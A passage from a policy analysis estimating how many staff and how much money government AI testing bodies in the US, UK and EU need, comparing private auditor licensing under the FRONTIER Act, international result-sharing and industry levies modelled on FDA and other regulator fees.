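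The federation's text contains no per-model term either. It gives shares of staff by function, with 40% to 60% in technical research and 25% to 35% in security operations, but evaluation work is split between the two. Technical research also includes work on alignment and the inner workings of models, and security operations include both attacking models and protecting the centre itself. These shares therefore don't reveal how many models the centre could test.

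The federation does propose a way to correct the centre's size later. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review the centre after three years and could recommend changes to its resources. Three years may be too long, since Kumar and Manning expect the yearly number of new models above 10^26 FLOP to grow almost fivefold between 2025 and 2028. Recalculating the caseload every year would take a few days of work and could show much sooner that the centre is too small.

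### Where Europe's figure of 160 comes from

The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). It did so because it found that the AI Office's projected staff and budget seem too small for enforcement. Christoph's summary includes no caseload or method behind the number. The Czech site AI Founders reports in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter, which shows support for the figure but does not help explain it.

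Other proposals for the AI Office are for about 200 staff. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, wanted the two units that implement the Act to have more than 200 people by the end of 2025. He compared the office with AISI, which then had over 150 staff, and with the EU's Digital Services Act enforcement team, which the Commission had promised to expand to 200. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal for 100 full-time staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole.

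Voss's comparisons are a fair way to show that the Commission had given AI less priority than social media. They do not establish that 200 is the right number, because the Digital Services Act team supervises different companies under a different law, and AISI had no law to enforce.

The formula offers a rough check on Pour Demain's recommendation of 160 people. Kumar and Manning's median of 48 new models above the EU threshold in 2028 would become about 66 in 2030 if their trend continued. Evaluating each of those 66 models once in full would take 138 people in total if e is 37, or 186 if e is 60. The recommendation is near the middle of that range, but this may be a coincidence, and the match assumes a full evaluation of every model, which the AI Act does not require.

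Most of the AI Office's routine work is likely to be reading what companies send it. Christoph suggests it could begin by asking every company that signed its code of practice to show how it meets its commitments. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. This work grows with the number of providers and documents as well as the number of models, so a European version of the formula would need another term for it.

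Suppose the office spends four person-weeks on the documents for each of 48 new models and evaluates five of the models in full. The documents would take about six people and the evaluations another six. Twelve people is far fewer than 160, so most of the case for a large office depends on other work, such as investigations, legal proceedings, and monitoring the risks from models already on the market. Investigations can be long and hard to predict, and a company facing a large fine will probably contest it. Christoph notes that the amendments to the Act, as they stood in May, also gave the office sole authority over many AI systems that companies build on their own models. A headcount based only on model tests would be far too low.

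### How the existing bodies compare

AISI is large enough to handle the example agency's caseload. That caseload of 60 screening tests and 21 full evaluations would take 29 evaluators at the midpoint estimates, or 51 on the illustrative values, which is between a third and somewhat over half of AISI's roughly 90 technical staff. Evaluating 80 models in full would take 94 evaluators even at the midpoint, and AISI could do it only by giving up its research or hiring more people. AISI's main difficulty at present is getting access to models, and a larger staff would not fix that.

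The American centre would have to be about two and a half to three times its present size to handle the example agency's work with 60 fixed staff. It has nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations. If half of its roughly 35 people worked on tests and it completed about 20 a year, each would have taken about 28 person-weeks, which is within the estimated range for a full evaluation. The centre can apparently do a respectable number of tests while devoting little staff time to everything else, but it probably has few people left to replace worn-out tests or to cope with several releases at once.

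The 34 posts in the administration's budget request for 2027 would bring the centre to about 70 people. That is below the 89 needed at the midpoint, but about 70 could manage the caseload if the centre kept its fixed staff to 40. Congress could also narrow the gap by having the centre evaluate fewer models in full.

In Europe, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the AI Office's planned resources did not seem to match its tasks, The Next Web reported. As enforcement began, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. These are probably the posts the Commission expects to fill during 2027, and they would bring the two enforcement units from 71 people to about 110.

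A staff of 110 is close to the 116 people that the formula gives for fully evaluating all 48 new models of 2028, at 37 person-weeks each. But many of the 110 will be lawyers and policy staff who have the rest of the Act to enforce. If 20 were full-time evaluators, they could complete about 17 full evaluations a year, or roughly one for every three new models. That would be useful for an office that tests selectively, as long as it hired people who can run the tests and did not have to reassign them whenever a legal case became urgent.

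## Dividing the work with private evaluators and other governments

The staffing calculation assumed that one public body runs every test. A government could instead license private firms to do some of the testing, contract outside experts, or use results from other countries. Each option saves officials testing time but adds the work of judging whether someone else's results are right.

American developers are about to hire auditors, but no federal law yet defines who is qualified to audit them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the month. All six had signed the White House accord on AI, which is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*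 (2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of American rules for frontier developers.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license auditors

The FRONTIER Act would turn this kind of auditing into a licensed profession. Only a summary of the revised bill is public, so the July text is still the best guide to the system's details.

That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require two kinds of audit. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Because a company can follow a weak framework, a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework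 and the company's other precautions are good enough.

To get a licence, a firm would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the firm's tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will check that developers fix problems, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

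The developer would choose its verifier from the licensed firms. For the yearly audits, the bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The bill has no such payment rule for verifiers and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write, so the rules for verifiers could be stricter or looser than those for the yearly audits.

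A verifier would assess a developer continuously and report at least every six months, including on models the developer uses only internally. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the fixes are adequate. If new evidence overturned an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. It would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk.

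Like the June draft, this system counts companies rather than models, which keeps the government's reading manageable. But the bill sets no minimum number of model tests, so the Under Secretary would have to use the licensing plans to make sure that verifiers test models thoroughly rather than mainly review documents.

Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is how the bill defines acceptable risk. That judgement is hard to delegate. A good laboratory can estimate how much a model helps with building a weapon, but it has no special skill in deciding how much medical progress would justify that help. Elected governments usually make such decisions, so the Under Secretary would probably have to give verifiers fairly detailed guidance.

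### What the government would still have to do

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the Under Secretary's duties, which include writing minimum requirements for safety frameworks, setting the rules for licences and assessments, defining which changes to a model are substantial, and setting up confidential channels for incident reports. The July text of the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in a one-sentence definition. Many of the regulations would be due within 180 days of enactment, so the office would need experienced staff almost immediately.

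Enforcement would take technical staff as well as lawyers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had already reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This rule gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but it works only if somebody discovers the failure. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years unless officials had its results checked.

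Courts would add little discipline, because the bill makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The main sanction verifiers would face is losing their licence. There is a reasonable case for the immunity, since no testing firm could pay for a catastrophe and few would enter the market if they might have to.

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, and the wording seems to allow a different verifier to do it. But that part of the bill gives the government no right to test the model with its own staff. Unless Congress added that right, officials would still depend on CAISSI's voluntary agreements to repeat a test themselves.

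The system would also start slowly. Developers would have up to a year to retain a verifier after the first licence went to a firm able to take on work. If the rules took 180 days and the first licence followed immediately, developers could wait about 18 months after enactment to retain a verifier, and the first report could come six months later. If no firm qualified, the duty to retain a verifier would never begin.

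### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Supporters of private verification mostly argue that it would add capacity quickly. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* says the bill would use the expertise and greater capacity of the industry's specialists while the Commerce Department set the licensing criteria. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, adding that verifiers would learn how the companies work and use models internally. Tests of finished models reveal little about these practices.

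Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verifier model, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. It also expects competition to improve the tests, because licensed firms could refine their methods without waiting for Congress. But competition could weaken the tests if developers choose their verifiers. A firm could then win clients by being better at finding problems or by being easier to satisfy, and a developer in a hurry to release a model has a reason to prefer the easier firm.

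Neutral assignment would take that choice away. The government would assign a verifier from the list of licensed firms, set the fee, collect it from the developer and pay the firm. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this kind of change works. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a sample of their readings checked. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

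The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment alone achieved. Measuring pollution from a chimney is also much easier than measuring what a frontier model can do. With only two or three licensed verifiers, there would be few firms to assign. Each firm would need months to learn a developer's systems, so assignments would probably have to last a few years. The fixed fee and the checks would be useful even in a small market.

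Developers can also weaken an audit by limiting what the auditor sees. Under the July text, a developer could make its yearly auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. Verifiers would have stronger rights. The developer would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and could impose only narrow security rules. Refusing would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which the largest developers could afford. Verifiers would also have to report any important limit on their access. This may be more useful than the fines, since officials could then discount a conclusion that the evidence did not support.

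The shortage of qualified firms is harder to fix. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology said that a certified group of assessors did not yet exist, and neither did many of the methods they would use. The opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, warns that a licensing system with too few inspectors could restrict companies as much as a ban would. This danger is greater under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, than under the FRONTIER Act, where a shortage would mainly delay reports. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialist work, so a firm without biologists could still get a licence. It would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many firms are licensed and whether they can meet demand.

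Critics disagree about how large a role audits should have. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a private research body, supports required audits for all frontier developers, AP reports. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would have the NSA review models, says third-party audits alone are not enough, according to amuse on X.

### Experts under government contract

Governments can hire the experts themselves so that developers don't choose their own auditors. The AI Office has done this from the start. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in six contracts. Five were for particular risks, including biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, and the sixth was for software to test agents.

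The EU AI Act's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts issues alerts about risky models and helps to develop testing methods. The AI Office can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. A part-time expert is well placed to notice that a new result in biology deserves attention, but less suited to spending a month eliciting a model's capabilities at short notice.

When the AI Office contracts out a test, its staff still have to define the test, obtain the model, choose a contractor without a conflict of interest, and understand the result well enough to defend it if the developer objects. Conflicts of interest may be common, because the firms that know how to test frontier models often also work for the developers.

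The US could use organisations that do not depend on developers for money. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint some federally funded research centres as assessors under Executive Order 14409. These centres are outside bodies that work mainly for the government, and their contracts restrict other work. The four proposed centres are the MITRE National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

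All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure facilities and relationships with the agencies involved. They would check the evaluations, while cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government divides the work similarly when it approves cloud services for federal agencies. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but thinks both are manageable.

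This is probably the quickest way for the US to add people who can work with classified tests. But the order's access period lasts at most 30 days, so a centre that spent ten days checking the NSA's work would use up at least a third of it. The centre would do better to examine the benchmark in advance and work alongside the NSA's testers when a model arrives. The centres would also need people with recent experience of eliciting capabilities from frontier models, which is a different skill from ordinary software security.

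### What one government can accept from another

A month before their joint test of o1, the British and American institutes together tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such cooperation improves a test by combining skills, but it does not save much work.

More countries cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it took its present name in December 2025. In a first trial, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. A later exercise tested models in ten languages. Dividing the work this way is sensible because an institute in Kenya can judge answers in Kiswahili better than one in London.

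Some things are much easier to share than others.

| What a government shares | What the recipient still has to do | What can prevent sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Software and methods | Learn to use them | Very little |
| Test tasks | Keep them secret and check that they still work | Classified content, fear of leaks |
| Scores and transcripts | Check the model version, token budget and elicitation | Confidentiality agreements with developers |
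| A judgement that a model is safe enough | Decide whether it fits its own law and risks | Different legal duties and aims |

Sharing scores and transcripts could save the most staff. Suppose two countries each need 21 full evaluations a year of the same models, and an evaluation takes 37 person-weeks. If they work separately, each country needs about 25 evaluators. Each needs only about 16 if it evaluates half the models, spends three person-weeks checking each of its partner's evaluations, and repeats one in five of those in full.

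The saving depends on both countries having access to the models. In September, the UK went 17 days without access to new American models. Under this arrangement, that could have left it unable to do its share of the work or check the American share. The UK would need spare evaluators for such periods, which would reduce the saving.

Secrecy limits what even close allies can share. An institute may be able to tell a partner that a model gave dangerous help with a weapon, but not what the testers asked or why the answer was dangerous. The partner can act on that warning if it trusts the institute, but has no way to check it. A finding that a model gave no dangerous help is even harder to accept on trust, because the partner needs to know how hard the testers tried to elicit such help.

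The EU faces an additional legal obstacle, because the AI Act lets the Commission give confidential information to foreign regulators only under an agreement that adequately protects it. AISI is not a regulator, so it is unclear whether it would qualify. AISI can more easily send results to the EU, but the AI Office could not fine a company based on a secret British test, since the company would have a right to answer the evidence. The office could instead use the British result as a reason to run its own evaluation.

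Governments also want to know different things. CAISI concentrates on national security, whereas the AI Act's systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights. An American finding that a model gives little help to hackers would be useful to EU regulators but would cover only some of the Act's risks. Governments should therefore share the evidence behind their conclusions wherever they can, and let each recipient apply its own standard.

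### When private auditors save public staff

In response to an OpenAI proposal that relied on private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology questioned whether the US needs a private market for assessment. It argued that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from nothing. It acknowledged that the government currently lacks the necessary model access, latest methods and staff, but thought the government could acquire them.

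A small calculation shows how the answer depends on the number of tests. It uses the earlier midpoint estimates of 60 fixed staff, 37 person-weeks per full evaluation and 31.5 testing weeks a year per evaluator. In the version with auditors, private firms evaluate every model. The public body keeps its 60 fixed staff, because it must still maintain its own tests, and adds 15 people to write rules, license firms and investigate conflicts of interest. It spends three person-weeks checking each private evaluation and fully repeats one in five, chosen at random. The three new figures are assumptions.

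| Full evaluations a year | Public staff if government tests everything | Public staff if it supervises auditors and repeats a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 | 77 |
| 15 | 78 | 80 |
| 21 | 85 | 82 |
| 48 | 116 | 91 |
| 80 | 154 | 101 |

Each additional evaluation takes about 1.17 public staff if the government does the testing and 0.33 if it supervises private evaluators. Because supervision also requires 15 extra supervisors, it needs fewer staff overall only above about 18 evaluations a year. Five developers with two assessments a year each would make 10, so on staff numbers alone the institute's argument holds for the present market.

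The break-even point is approximate. It falls to about 12 evaluations a year if each takes 54 person-weeks, and rises to about 36 if each takes 20. Repeating half the private tests instead of a fifth puts it at about 30. A government could lower the break-even point by cutting its own research and test-building, but it would then be less likely to notice that the auditors' methods were out of date.

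Repeating a fifth of the tests also gives limited protection. If auditors wrongly passed 4 of 80 models, repeating the tests on 16 would have about a 60% chance of including at least one of the four. If they wrongly passed 1 of 21, repeating the tests on four would have only a 19% chance of including it. Officials should therefore choose some repeats because a report looks weak or a model looks unusual, and choose the rest at random so that auditors cannot predict them.

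Private auditing does not reduce the total number of skilled people needed. With 80 evaluations a year, it would require 101 public staff and about 94 private evaluators, or about 195 people instead of 154. That total excludes the firms' managers and the staff they would need to build their own tests. Private firms can pay more and may attract people who would not work for the government, but they could also recruit the government's own testers.

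The institute's other two claims are less certain. Government testing might not be faster, because CAISSI is small and its hiring takes time, though the FRONTIER Act's timetable of up to two years before a first report is also slow. Government testers would be more independent of the companies, but not necessarily of politicians, as the White House's treatment of CAISI showed. A licensed firm whose reports the law requires developers to publish, even with redactions, could be harder to silence.

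Screening saves more public staff than private auditing in this example. A body that screens 80 models and fully evaluates a fifth of them needs about 84 people, compared with 101 if auditors evaluate all 80. Its 16 full evaluations are just under the break-even point for private auditing. A government mainly concerned with staff numbers should therefore improve its screening first, and consider private auditors if it still has more than about 20 full evaluations a year or wants regular inspection of how the companies operate.

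It would have to decide well before it reached that number. In Kumar and Manning's median projections, the yearly number of new models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP passes 20 in 2027. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, the first verifier's report might not arrive until early 2029.

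## Paying for testing as the number of models grows

More models cross a fixed threshold each year, so a testing body's work grows without a new law, but its budget grows only if legislators vote to raise it. If the American centre had to evaluate every new model above 10^26 FLOP on its usual $10 million a year, it would have about $1.4 million per model in 2025, $590,000 in 2026 and $290,000 in 2028, based on Kumar and Manning's medians. At IFP's cost of $350,000 per employee, and using the midpoint estimates, the evaluators' time for one full evaluation costs about $410,000. By 2028 the centre's whole budget would not cover the evaluators' time, even if it stopped building new tests.

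### What Congress is considering

In the US, a law can authorise spending on an agency, but the agency gets the money only through a separate appropriations act. Most of the larger sums proposed for the centre are authorisations.

The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would give the centre $27 million in actual money. The same request would cut NIST, the centre's parent agency, by 54% to $854 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About two thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress added for 2026. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it may understate what officials would ask for today.

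H.R. 9363, the bill to give the centre a basis in statute, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would double the recent appropriation, but it would stay flat for six years while the number of models grew. In 2028 it would provide about $590,000 per new model above 10^26, the same as $10 million provides in 2026.

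The bill's sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, calls $20 million "insufficient". In June, he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He may have done so because of a House rule that, according to Transformer, stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Rep. Lori Trahan, would also authorise $100 million.

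Obernolte mainly argues that the centre would have too many responsibilities for the lower amount. FedScoop reported that Obernolte added at a July hearing that the centre's work matters more as models improve, and cited the Hugging Face break-in. Obernolte also conceded that nobody can yet say exactly how much the centre needs. At IFP's average of about $450,000 per person, $100 million would pay for about 220 people, who could complete nearly 140 full evaluations a year under the staffing formula. The case for $100 million therefore depends on the centre's other duties, or on a law that requires several tests of each model.

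None of this is close to becoming law. The drafters split the Great American AI Act into 11 bills, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

The appropriations are late too. A stopgap law keeps most government spending at 2026 levels until 11 December. The House has passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft would give NIST $1.1 billion, but the committee Republicans' summary gives no separate figure for the centre.

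Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House is preparing for another stopgap, to 31 March. A stopgap excludes money for new programmes unless Congress grants an exception, and the main exceptions the White House has requested are for weapons, submarines, NASA's moon programme and wildfires, according to Rosenberg's *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (2026). Under this stopgap, the centre would run on roughly its old appropriation for half of fiscal 2027, without the federal loan it had in 2026. Even if Congress granted the full $27 million in April, the centre would be unlikely to fill many of the 34 new posts before the fiscal year ended in September.

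The administration could act sooner. NIST's leaders can move money between programmes in its main research account, about 70% of which is flexible, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off investments. Other agencies could also buy evaluations from the centre. Its income would then rise with the number of tests, but IFP regards such purchases, like staff loans, as a stopgap.

### Longer budgets in Britain and the EU

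AISI can plan further ahead, because its department has set out AISI's budget until 2029/30. The extra money the government promised in October could raise that budget by two thirds, but in Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, the yearly number of new models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP doubles between 2026 and 2028. No British law requires AISI to test all of these models, so it can test fewer if money runs short.

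The AI Office's staff will probably grow faster than its caseload for a year. The hiring planned for 2027 would enlarge its two enforcement units by more than half, while the yearly number of new models above the EU threshold rises by a quarter. Staffing after that is less certain because the EU's current long-term budget ends in 2027, and later posts will have to be funded from the next one. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also has no yearly levy on model providers like the one the Commission charges large online platforms.

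### How other regulators charge industry

Drug companies have helped pay for reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. Each year, the FDA takes a base amount, adds inflation, and forecasts how many applications, meetings and other submissions it will receive. It converts the forecast into staff time and raises the total if its reviewers could not handle the work. This workload adjustment is the part most relevant to AI because it lets the budget grow with the caseload without a new vote on the amount.

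The FDA sets its drug fees to raise about $1.5 billion a year. To set the fee for each application, it divides a fifth of that total by the number of applications it expects. It divides the rest by the number of approved products that owe an annual fee. In fiscal 2026, an application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million, and the annual fee was about $442,000 per product. A small company can get a waiver for its first application.

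The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2002 that the FDA's fees had let it hire more reviewers and approve drugs sooner. But the fees came with performance goals, such as reviewing 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months after a two-month filing period. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to be withdrawn or to need a serious warning later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines are a more likely cause than the fees, though the FDA and industry negotiated the two together.

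The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some excluded activities. It bills applicants and operators for time spent on their cases, at $318 an hour in fiscal 2025. It divides the remaining costs of supervising power reactors equally among the operating reactors, which comes to more than $5 million per reactor each year.

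This formula determines who pays, but Congress still sets the commission's budget, so an operator can't reduce it by withholding a fee. When some companies close, the rest have to cover the fixed costs. The number of American reactors fell from 104 in 2012 to about 95, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee. Developers of new designs complained that hourly billing left them with an open-ended bill, and a 2024 law more than halved the hourly rate for advanced reactors, to $148. There is little direct evidence that the fees themselves have made reviews faster or more lenient.

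The EU charges very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, an annual fee for their supervision. The Commission estimates its supervision costs for the year and divides them among the services in proportion to their EU users. A company's fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit. The first round raised about €45 million.

A company that reports no profit therefore pays nothing, however many users it has, and the others cover its share up to their own caps. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act, but the court left the fees in force for up to a year to let the Commission correct this. It is too early to say much about how the fee affects the Commission's independence,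 though the Commission has opened formal cases against both companies while charging them. Platforms do not need the Commission's approval to operate, so there are no approval times for the fee to shorten.

The profit cap would work poorly for frontier AI because several leading developers have run large losses while building the models that most need testing. A levy on revenue would be more reliable.

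### A levy per model or on revenue

At least one American proposal would charge AI companies for testing. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would create a federal authority, funded by charter fees, to manage tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework is not yet a bill, and the fee amounts would depend on how Congress divided the cost.

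At $450,000 per person, the 78 people needed for 15 full evaluations a year would cost about $35 million. The 154 people needed for 80 evaluations would cost about $69 million. The table divides these costs among the companies in a hypothetical market, where two large developers each have yearly revenue of $80 billion, three medium ones each have $13 billion, and the small ones each have $250 million.

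| Payment by each company | 15 models, levy per model | 15 models, levy on revenue | 80 models, levy per model | 80 models, levy on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer (4 models, later 16) | $9.3 million | $14 million | $13.8 million | $26.9 million |
| Medium developer (1 model, later 8) | $2.3 million | $2.3 million | $6.9 million | $4.4 million |
| Small developer (1 model; 4 such companies, later 24) | $2.3 million | $44,000 | $860,000 | $84,000 |
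| Rate | $2.3 million per model | 0.018% of revenue | $860,000 per model | 0.034% of revenue |

The levy per model falls as the number of models grows because more models share the fixed costs. A government that set the levy at $2.3 million would collect about $187 million from 80 models, nearly three times what it needed. If it set the levy at $860,000 and only 15 models were covered, it would collect $13 million of the $35 million it needed.

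The government can solve both problems by separating fixed and variable costs. In this example, the 60 fixed staff cost $27 million a year and each full evaluation adds about $530,000. The government could recalculate the total every year from the expected number of tests, much as the FDA does, and then choose how to collect it.

A company's departure also affects the two levies differently. Suppose that, in the 15-model case, one of the large developers stops making frontier models. The body would save only about $2 million, because most of its costs are fixed. At the same rates, the levy per model would raise $9.3 million less and the levy on revenue $14 million less. To cover the remaining costs, the government would have to raise the levy per model by 28%, to $3 million, or the levy on revenue by 57%, to 0.027%.

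A levy on revenue is therefore more exposed to the loss of one rich company. The remaining companies would still pay a small rate after the increase, but they might have little warning of it. The body could keep a reserve of about four months' spending, which would cover the first year's $12 million shortfall and give the government time to reset the rate.

Under a levy per model, developers could save money by describing new models as updates to old ones, which would make the caseload harder to forecast. The levy would also fall on whoever submits a model, so it would raise nothing from the foreign developer of an open-weight model that anyone can download. Taxpayers or domestic companies would have to pay for testing those models.

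It seems better to base the total that developers pay on the testing workload, and to divide it among them according to revenue. A modest fee per evaluation would also make sense for large developers, because it would discourage them from submitting many near-identical versions of a model.

### Influence, speed and smaller companies

The main objection to a levy is that the testing body would come to depend on the companies it tests. Industry fees pay for around two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, next in 2027, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with industry. This gives the companies regular influence over what the agency promises to do. In the AI example, far fewer companies would be paying, and two developers would pay about 80% of the levy on revenue.

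Congress could reduce this danger by making the levy compulsory and permanent and setting the total by a published formula, so that a company could not lower its bill by complaining about a test result. Under the EPIC Act, which IFP supports, a nonprofit foundation could accept industry donations for some of the centre's activities. Donations may be acceptable for fellowships, but they offer less protection than a levy because a donor who disliked an evaluation could stop giving.

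Tax funding does not guarantee independence either. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so companies already have a voice in its budget. The White House also removed the centre's director and stopped most of its publications while the centre had no fee income.

A levy also would not free the body entirely from the yearly budget process. The FDA can collect its drug fees only to the extent that appropriations acts allow, and during the shutdown in autumn 2025 it could not accept new applications that required a fee. Congress could instead let an AI testing body spend its levy without a yearly vote, but Congress would lose some control over the body.

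Companies that pay for reviews are likely to demand quick ones, and Carpenter's finding is a good reason to take this seriously. But the platform fee shows that a government can charge for supervision without promising a decision date. AI testers will face pressure to be quick however they are funded, because several American proposals already set time limits and releases are worth a lot of money. The levy could reduce this pressure by paying for enough staff to meet deadlines with less temptation to shorten tests, as long as the testing body's income did not depend on approvals. The body's published targets should include how often a repeated test confirms the first result, as well as how long tests take.

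The easiest objection to answer is that a levy would burden smaller developers. A levy of $2.3 million per model would take almost 1% of a small developer's yearly revenue in the example and about 0.01% of a large one's, and it could discourage new competitors. The levy on revenue would take the same share from both.

Exempting small companies would also cost much less under a levy on revenue. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If a government used the revenue test alone to decide who pays, all the small developers in the example would be exempt. With 80 models, the other companies would pay about $21 million more under a levy per model, but only $2 million more under a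 levy on revenue. Exempt companies' models that crossed the threshold would still need testing, so the exemption should cover only the payment.
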